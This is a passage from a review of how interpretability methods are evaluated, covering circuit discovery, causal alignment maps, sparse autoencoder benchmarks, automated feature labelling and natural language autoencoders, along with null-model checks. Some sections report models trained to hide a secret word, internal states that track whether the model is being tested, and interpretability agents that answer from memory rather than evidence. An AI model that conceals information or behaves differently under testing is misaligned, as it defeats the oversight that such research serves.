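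The circuits looked specialised by band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable in all five models. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Tests of what the circuits do gave different results. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all the bands and the control, added those that ACDC had selected for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. Accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band the connections came from. In every model except the smallest, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common connections and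 the full circuit. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band were also interchangeable, although in the largest model only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs.

They attribute this to redundancy. If two connections carry the same information, cutting either one hardly changes the output, so ACDC cuts one and then has to keep the other. Small differences between prompts determine which one it keeps. The search therefore picks one of many circuits that do the same job, and the differences between these circuits reveal little about the model.

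A method that never finds a difference would give the same result, so they also tested the procedure on models with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers in which a cue at the start of the prompt decides whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. In six of the models, disabling the attention heads in the upper layers impaired only the copying, while disabling the MLPs there impaired only the recall. Circuits for the two tasks shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated runs on one task, and the connections specific to one task didn't help with the other. The procedure can therefore tell two mechanisms apart, at least in small models built to have them.

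This makes some of Geng and colleagues' misrankings less worrying. If two circuits are versions of the same mechanism, it hardly matters that the score ranks the one with two fewer correct answers higher. Choosing a circuit that loses five or more points is still a problem.

The case for a single mechanism still relies mostly on the intervention that found the circuits. The transfer tests, like the search, fill the cut connections with resampled signals. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated these tests with zeros instead, but accuracy in the three largest models fell almost to nothing, which left little to compare. In another test, they copied the model's whole internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, and the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But they copied it in the later layers, around or after the point where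 the prediction settles, so the copied state may already have contained the answer. ACDC also keeps or cuts each connection for all word positions at once, so it would miss mechanisms that use the same connections at different positions. The experiments with two known mechanisms are the most independent evidence, because their labels came from disabling large groups of components before any search for a circuit.

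Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, instead of only the selected ones, so they score a different circuit from the one the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can also make a circuit look better than it is. It raised the accuracy of the common core from between 0.12 and 0.62 to between 0.51 and 0.99, depending on the model. Miller and colleagues, however, got lower scores for the IOI circuit when they kept whole components.

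### Maps fitted to make the test succeed

A circuit identifies which parts of a model matter but not what they compute. To show that a model follows a particular algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions, which raise a harder problem. Suppose a network must decide whether (*a* = *b*) and (*c* = *d*) are both true or both false. One possible algorithm computes a variable *v*, which is true if *a* = *b*, and then checks whether *v* matches the truth value of *c* = *d*. If *a* and *b* are equal in one input but *c* and *d* aren't, the right answer is "no". Replacing *v* with its value from another input, where *a* and *b* differ, changes the algorithm's answer to "yes", because both comparisons are then false. If the network follows this algorithm, replacing its internal representation of *v* with the one from the other input should change its answer too.

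To make the swap, researchers have to know where the network stores *v*. It is probably spread over many neurons, so they look for an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the network's hidden state *h* as a new list of numbers of the same length. They reserve some positions in the new list for *v*, copy those positions from the other input, and convert the result back:

*h*′ = φ⁻¹( φ(*h*) with the reserved positions taken from φ(*h*_other) )

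The standard method, distributed alignment search, finds φ by training. With *y* as the answer that the algorithm predicts after the swap:

training: adjust φ to maximise the network's log-probability of *y* after the swap

score: the share of swaps after which *y* is the network's top answer

Researchers call this score interchange intervention accuracy. It is calculated on new inputs, but it measures the same kind of success that the training optimized for. Training changes only φ and leaves the network's weights fixed, so a high score could mean either that the network follows the algorithm or that training φ made it appear to.

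Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, some φ always makes the score perfect. Their theorem covers any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different hidden states.
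- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to assign a separate place to each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The conditions suggest why the result holds. If a hidden state identifies its input, φ can in effect look up the input, compute *v* and write it into the reserved positions. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can convert the mixture into a hidden state that produces the required answer, which the third condition guarantees exists. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. They consider the conditions reasonable for real networks but note that the second and third can fail.

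A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so the researchers trained flexible neural networks as maps for several Pythia models on the IOI task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names in the sentence. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet the maps achieved perfect scores on models of every size with random weights, which had learned nothing. The smallest models even scored lower after training than before it. A network with random weights is a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism, and this test can't distinguish it from a trained one. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, so the problem occurs in more cases than the theorem proves.

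These scores came from held-out sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. The algorithm's variable records only the order of the names, so a map that had found it should have worked for any names. Changing the names could reveal this failure because the maps relied on the overlap between training and test names.

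*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

### Whether linear maps solve the problem

Most researchers restrict φ to linear maps, usually rotations. A rotation can turn the hidden state so that *v* lies along the reserved positions, but it can't look up inputs or carry out logical steps. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that the restriction helps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did and was close to perfect only at the end, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. Networks that haven't learned the task therefore fail the test when φ is linear.

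The restriction to linear maps also assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions in its hidden state. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of a match between network and algorithm doesn't require this. In the network for the equality task, linear maps found the variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third. The difference disappeared with flexible maps, so it may not show where the computation happens. Either the third layer still holds the variables in a non-linear form or the flexible maps recreated them, and we can't tell which from the scores.

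*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the assumption. It reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found such variables in small recurrent networks. This support is limited because most researchers search with linear maps, which would miss such a variable. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence of more complex representations in language models.

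Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* shows that some of them link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable researchers are looking for. In one experiment, a rotation combined with another linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were too weak to find anything meaningful in tasks that need more flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps had learned part of the task themselves.

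The linear restriction makes it possible for the test to fail, so a pass is some evidence that the network uses the variable, especially if the same map fails on a network with random weights. But the restriction also assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. If a linear map fails, the network may not use the variable, or it may store it in another form. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view because linear scores track the model's performance, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They recommend deciding case by case.

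### What statistical guarantees can fix

Some problems with these scores are purely statistical. Researchers check results while an experiment is running, stop when the number looks good, focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, and report the best of several circuits. Any of these practices invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods that remain valid in these cases.

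He starts by defining the score as an average over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions. If θ is this average, a normal 95% confidence interval contains θ with 95% probability after a fixed number of tests. Asiaee uses a confidence sequence instead, a series of intervals *C*₁, *C*₂, … with a stronger guarantee:

P(θ lies in *C*ₙ for every *n* at once) ≥ 0.95

With a confidence sequence, researchers can check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they want, but the interval is wider. For a score between 0 and 1, his simplest fixed interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the estimate after 2,000 tests, and the matching confidence sequence extends 0.07. A more refined version, which narrows faster when the results vary little, extended only about 0.005 on either side for circuits in GPT-2.

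Two further corrections account for selection. If researchers test a suspicious kind of intervention three times as often as it occurs in the population, they give each of those results a third of the weight, so the average still describes the original population. If they compare several circuits and report the best, they have to use a stricter error rate for each one, which addresses the double dipping that inflated the correlations in the brain imaging studies.

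Asiaee tested circuits for the IOI task by running a corrupted prompt, restoring the signals of the circuit's components from the original prompt, and measuring how much of the logit difference came back. A circuit of three attention heads recovered 96.4%, and 840 tests were enough to certify that the true figure is at least 95%. The certification doesn't change the intervention, however, and Miller and colleagues warn that restoring signals this way can also let information from the original prompt flow through connections outside the circuit. Restored heads near the output may only pass on an answer that other components computed. Asiaee's formula also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides the overshoot that troubled Miller and colleagues.

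The certified number also depends on how severe the interventions are. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and swapped the values of random units between inputs. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are sound estimates for the same simplified network, but the statistics can't establish which swap rate matters for the explanation. Asiaee acknowledges that his method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but doesn't address identification, the question of whether that quantity captures the mechanism.

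Sutter and colleagues' random networks show that a statistical guarantee covers only the population tested. Their flexible maps have a high true score on new sentences with familiar names, so a confidence sequence for that population would converge near 100%, and every statistical guarantee would hold. The result would be a statistically valid certificate that an untrained network follows the algorithm. The score is low only on sentences with unfamiliar names, and researchers would have to think of that test themselves.

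## Learned features and written descriptions graded by proxy

A circuit explains one behaviour at a time, while researchers use sparse autoencoders to catalogue everything a layer of a model represents, often as tens of thousands of features. They have no list of the right features to check the catalogue against, so they rely on proxy scores. Networks that have learned nothing can also do well on some of these scores, as they did with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps.

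### Scoring an autoencoder on its own objective

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector *x* of activity from one layer and computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature (ReLU turns negative values into zero), and each column of *W*₂ is that feature's direction, usually with length 1. The vector *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*. In the standard version, training minimises

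loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the feature strengths, that pushes most features to zero. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features.

Researchers report reconstruction error and sparsity on new text. Using new text guards against memorisation, but both measures come from the training objective, and neither tests whether a feature matches a concept the model uses. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that unreadable directions would satisfy that objective just as well.

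The loss can even be lower for the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a dog activates both. An autoencoder with these two directions needs two features of strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. Another autoencoder replaces "dog" with the diagonal between the two directions. It reconstructs the same activity with one feature of strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second autoencoder has the lower loss, although its "animal" feature does not activate on texts about dogs. Researchers call this fault feature absorption.

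The objective also doesn't fully determine which features an autoencoder learns. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding that training runs of the same autoencoder with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of problem underspecification, because many different explanations fit the same data equally well.

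### Benchmarks for learned features

*SAEBench* (2025), now the standard suite, collects metrics that go beyond the training objective. Chanin tested their reliability by rerunning each metric five times on one autoencoder to see how large a difference between two single scores must be to be meaningful. He also checked the metrics on artificial data, where he could calculate how well each autoencoder had recovered the true features.

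| Metric | What it checks | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession, from a few features | 0.012 (5 features) | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off a concept's features damages the classifier for that concept and spares the others | 0.083 (50 features) | −0.03 (10 features), 0.60 (500) |
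| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off features removes a planted bias from a classifier | 0.031 (10 features) | 0.65 (10 features), −0.64 (500) |
| RAVEL | Whether features can change one fact about an entity and leave related facts alone | 0.004 (disentanglement score) | Not testable |
| Automated labelling | Whether a short description predicts when a feature is active | 0.016 | Not testable |

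The average TPP score with 50 features was 0.094, and two scores would have to differ by nearly that much for the difference to be reliable. A version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable metric overall.

The artificial data come from SynthSAEBench, which Chanin helped to build. It has 16,384 random directions, and each activation is the sum of the few that are active, plus a constant. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations and added a perfect one, made from the true directions. The perfect autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP with ten features was unrelated to quality on the features the autoencoders were large enough to learn, but it correlated at 0.42 with quality on rarer features, which served as a negative control.

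The benchmark's data are sparse sums of linear directions, which is exactly the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes it will find. Failures are therefore more informative than successes, because if a metric misranks autoencoders under such favourable conditions, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. Sparse probing passed, but a language model's activity may have structure that isn't sparse or linear, and this benchmark can't test how the metric behaves then. Chanin accepts that passing his checks doesn't prove a metric correct for language models. Automated labelling and RAVEL weren't tested because they need real language.

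Chanin's other argument against SCR and TPP is weaker. Both scores fell during training when computed with 500 features, and he takes this as a clear sign of a bad metric. This assumes that training improves the features, which the dog example gives reason to doubt. For SCR, the negative correlation on artificial data independently supports his conclusion. For TPP with 500 features, the evidence is mixed, because the score correlated at 0.60 with how well the autoencoder had found the true directions but at −0.49 with how accurately the autoencoder's features fired.

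Chanin compared four close variants of one architecture and could confidently tell them apart on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. So the most precise measurements available are of the training objective. The metrics' rankings of very different autoencoders agreed moderately (average correlation 0.44), but their rankings of the close variants that developers usually compare hardly agreed (0.08).

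Good proxy scores haven't reliably translated into usefulness either. Chanin cites studies in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels noisy, and in which steering a model with such features worked less well than prompting it. These comparisons don't settle whether the features are real, because a feature could describe a model accurately and still be a poor detector. More worryingly, he reports that in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), baselines with random features matched trained autoencoders on automated labelling, sparse probing and causal editing.

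### One model writes the label, another grades it

Nobody can name tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers automate the work:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model the passages with the strongest activity and ask for a short description.
3. Give a language model the description and other passages, and ask it where the feature is active.
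4. Score the match between these predictions and the recorded activity.

In the original version of the test, a language model uses the description to predict how active the feature is at each word, and researchers correlate the predictions with the real values. In fuzzing, a version that takes less compute, the model sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Researchers usually summarise the answers as an AUROC, the probability that a correct example gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

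The description and its test normally use passages from the same collection. If a feature responds to legal documents, and every legal document in the collection contains the word "court", the description "the word 'court'" will score well. Šekrst and Geld note that the method's inventors warned about this. The score can't distinguish a description of the feature from a description of something correlated with it, and the second kind may fail on different data.

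The same model often writes and grades the descriptions, so a vague phrase can pass because the grader interprets it the way the writer did. The format also assumes that one short description fits each feature. In a trained Pythia model, one feature's label covered both "security" in the sense of protection and "oz" as a unit of weight. Such a feature may be a real part of the model's internal representation that no phrase describes well, or a fault of the autoencoder, and a low labelling score wouldn't show which. A high score concerns only when the feature is active, not what the model does with it.

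### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high labelling scores require a trained model at all. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
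- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the original embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at the input) left in place;
- a control, in which every occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector, so that no word had a consistent representation.

Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues labelled 100 features from each and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in the smallest model. The randomised versions' reconstruction scores were also broadly closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In a separate check on the 1-billion-parameter model, an autoencoder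 with far fewer features and four active at a time reconstructed the activity clearly worse but got similar labelling scores.

A simple calculation suggests why random networks do so well. Suppose a layer's input is *x* = *Dz*, where *D* holds the directions of the features and *z* is sparse. If the layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, its output is *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active for each input, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. In Heap and colleagues' small experiments, the sparse structure seemed to survive those steps, or even to grow. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their main result.

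One feature from the untrained model was active on the word "papers". Its label mentioned written documents such as academic papers and court documents, but its strongest examples included "abrasive papers". The feature apparently tracks the word regardless of its meaning. A grader would still predict the feature's activity well, because the label contains the word.

Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models it stayed low. Some features of the trained model were active on many different words and still matched their labels, whereas in randomised models broader features tended to have worse labels. These differences do not show up in the average labelling score.

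Earlier work partly conflicts with this result. One study found that labelling scores clearly differed between trained and random single-layer transformers, and another found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from chess models after training. Heap and colleagues see the first finding as consistent with the wider gap in their own small models. They attribute the second to the difference in data, since language is already sparse in a way that corresponds to meaning and a chess position need not be. They also say that an autoencoder may be faithful to the simple computation a random network performs. That seems right, since a feature description such as "active on the word 'papers'" is true of the untrained network. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned a concept.

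### Agents that explain circuits

Language models can also run the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, and tools for viewing attention patterns and copying activations between prompts. The agent proposed and tested hypotheses and described what each component does, using about 14 tool calls per component. Another language model, GPT-5, then matched each description to one from the published analysis.

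The agent looked competitive with human experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its description in one go. Haklay and colleagues found several problems with this comparison. When they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed specific attention heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. For a task about tracking which object is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one. The published answers can also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous word, but that word got the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples.

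Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results for the IOI circuit with shuffled ones to test whether the agent used its evidence. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was noise, then fell sharply. The fall rules out pure recall, but the stable accuracy before it could reflect either memory or an ability to detect the pattern despite the noise.

They propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. A head has one set of weights that decides where it looks (KQ) and another that decides what it copies (OV). Haklay and colleagues swap each set separately and define

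distance = ½ (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's predictions change. A grouping of heads scores well if heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. Scores run from −1 to 1. Random groupings averaged −0.28 to −0.18 on five tasks, published ones scored 0.02 to 0.21, and the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07. Groupings that scored better tended to agree more with the published ones on four of the tasks, but not on the Pythia version of IOI.

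The swap test can reveal an error in a published analysis, which matching cannot. But an agent that had memorised a correct grouping would also pass, so the test can't distinguish investigation from recall. It also doesn't use the descriptions, so exchanging those of two groups would leave the score unchanged. And if two heads have little influence on the output, swapping them changes little even if they do different things. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

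### Turning activations into text

Other tools do without a dictionary of features and train a language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description *d* of a vector *h*, and the reconstructor, which sees only the text, tries to recover *h*:

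loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(*d*)‖²

The main score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. The tools built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8. As with sparse autoencoders, the score is also the training objective, and they say that nothing in it requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the vector. The readable English comes mainly from a preliminary stage that trains both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each vector, so the verbaliser starts out as a summariser of the input.

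*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two tools that write such summaries for the model Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the normal way and the other on deliberately false statements written by Claude. The normal tool explained 70% of the variance and the other 68%, although a judge found only 0.7% of the second tool's claims true of the text, compared with 7.6% of the normal tool's. The normal tool's figure was 21% before the reconstruction training began. Both tools used a small model and a fifth of the usual documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance (61%), but its claims were true far more often (64% of those about a text's theme and 24% of those about details).

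One likely reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word correctly, and the reconstructor depends heavily on that quotation. A tool trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 67% of the variance. The false claims might also follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to decode.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to test whether descriptions identify their activations and whether they get the details right. Descriptions fitted their own activation better than descriptions from other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. But in 35 cases comparing the original with a copy altered to make one claim false, the original fitted better only 60.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance given the standard error of 6.7 points. The test had to treat the tool's own description as true, and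 since such descriptions contain many errors, some pairs may have compared one faulty description with another. The result still shows that a description can identify a vector without getting its details right.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that scores on all its tests improved in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written and how the model was solving a maths problem.

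### The input, the describer or the model's state

Some tools answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. The describer may recover the input text from the activation and answer from that, so correct answers can be weaker evidence than they seem, even if they look more convincing than reconstruction. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this confound text inversion and say it makes such tools hard to evaluate. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for it by giving the describer the original text and no activations. On some tasks, the activations appeared to add nothing.

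A better test holds the text constant and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models, made by training four base models to conceal one of three words ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The verbalisers, trained only on the base models, named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. The same text produced three different answers depending on which word the model was hiding, which text inversion can't explain. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also recovered the secret word for most such models by describing the difference between the altered model's activations and the base model's.

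Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that an ordinary model, with no planted secret, has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or a writer's native language, and gave it either the text or a verbaliser's descriptions of its own activations while reading the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. This is good evidence that the verbaliser does more than repeat the input. The extra accuracy could still come from the verbaliser itself, because it is a copy of Qwen that has had extra training and may have become better at guessing such things from recovered fragments of text. Training a copy in the same way on text alone would help to settle this.

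The same study has less encouraging results for claims about why a model acted. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, and asked a judge to predict the result from the description. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They cite another study in which several activation-reading tools, including this kind, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Rewarding descriptions for claims that are true of the text made those claims more accurate, but it can't directly correct false claims about the model's reasoning, because those can't be checked against the text.

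Confidence ratings may not flag the errors either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that, for one model, a numerical confidence measure was higher on average for wrong answers than for correct ones. Scoring a fixed set of confidence labels by their probability worked better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborate important findings by other means instead of relying on reconstruction. One description suggested that Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to Claude's activity. The rhyme changed about half the time. They also found that references to being tested appeared in descriptions more often during tests than during ordinary use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic.

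Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a state that has causal influence or that tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they dispute its label. If prompts were made more realistic, a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way as a belief about being tested. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a prompt that looks artificial but gives no reason to suspect a test, or one that looks realistic but does give a reason.

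Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' strongest supporting evidence came from the training data, outside the model itself. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. The search could have found no such prompts even if the descriptions reconstructed the activations well.

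## Checks that do not rest on the method's own assumptions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. One independent test is Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' search of the training data. Researchers can also run a method on a system with nothing to find, hide a behaviour in a model for someone else to discover, or predict how a model will react to a change. These tests also rest on assumptions, but mostly different ones from those of the methods they check.

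### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in its brain that predicted the emotional situations because it did not correct for multiple tests. Without that correction, testing 10,000 voxels at p < 0.001 will flag about ten by chance.

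*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the name for any full analysis that still returns an explanation when researchers run it on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Heap and colleagues' labels for untrained networks are an example, and so are Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps. A correction for multiple tests would not remove these two, because the effects are far above chance. They are just no larger in a trained network than in a random one. The paper therefore makes the random network the standard of comparison:

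1. Choose a statistic *T* that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe (a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's internal activity).
2. Calculate *T* for the trained model.
3. Make *B* null models, for instance by redrawing all the weights at random, and run the whole method again on each.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + number of null models with *T* at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

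Suppose a probe detects sentiment with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If 9 of 100 randomised networks also reach 80%, then *p* = (9 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.10, and the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The test is valid for any number of randomised networks, but with 20 the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models each.

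| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer is clearly better than guessing | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Layers beat always naming the commonest class | Only the middle layers are better, and by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Even the embeddings are far better than guessing | The final layers are better |

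The first row is compatible with BERT having information about sentiment. A random network also turns different words into different activity, so a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. The comparison separates what the trained layers add from what was already in the input. For the places, the null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%.

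The meaning of a pass therefore depends on the null model. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, use a partly trained checkpoint or shuffle the labels, and each choice rules out a different alternative explanation. A fully random network is the easiest null model to beat, and the paper itself calls this a low bar.

### Heat maps for random weights

Adebayo and colleagues applied the same idea to attribution methods in 2018. They randomised an image classifier's weights and drew its saliency maps again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that the maps can remain visually plausible after the randomisation. If a map looks the same before and after, it can't be showing what the network learned.

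Akhavan Rahnama later objected that a bad result doesn't show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. For example, a network with random weights may still respond strongly to sharp edges. A correct map of that network would highlight those edges and so resemble the map for the trained network.

The randomisation test can refute a claim that a map depends on what the network learned, but passing it doesn't show that the map is right. A program that used the weights only to seed a random pattern would pass, because it would draw a completely different map after the weights were randomised.

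### Random circuits as opponents

A claim about a circuit needs a different opponent, because the claim is that these particular components matter more than others in the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into statistical tests. They began with three strict ones:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often (between 40% and 60% of the time).
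- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the rest of the model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter. To find out how little a useless connection matters, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of cutting a connection on one of them.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
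| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The greater-than and IOI circuits come from GPT-2, and the induction and Docstring circuits come from much smaller models. Removing about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

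Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the test finds no significant difference or dependence, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference or dependence. The equivalence test also counts wins but ignores their size, so a circuit that was far too confident on half the prompts and far too underconfident on the rest would pass.

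The published IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which rules out luck as an explanation for their scores. The same result would be weaker evidence for a circuit that an algorithm had selected for its faithfulness, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' comparison with random sets. Rerunning the whole search on a randomised network would be a fairer comparison in that case.

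The tests still replace signals, so they also have the problems of that intervention. When Shi and colleagues used signals from corrupted prompts, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out just the IOI or greater-than circuit. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. They concluded that a knockout score alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

### Many explanations can pass

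*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways for an explanation to fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the analysis lacks a correction such as the one for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
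- **Mismatch:** the measurement isn't about the claim, as when a probe can read a concept and researchers report that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and null models deal with much of the mismatch. Neither helps with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four. An explanation is identifiable if the measurements rule out the alternatives.

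The paper's example is a model with an input *X* that is 0 or 1. Two internal components, *A* and *B*, both copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Researchers score a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. A circuit containing *A*, *B*, or both reproduces the output perfectly and would score better than an empty circuit. The circuits containing only *A* and only *B* tie for smallest, and no general preference for simplicity can break the tie because the two components are interchangeable.

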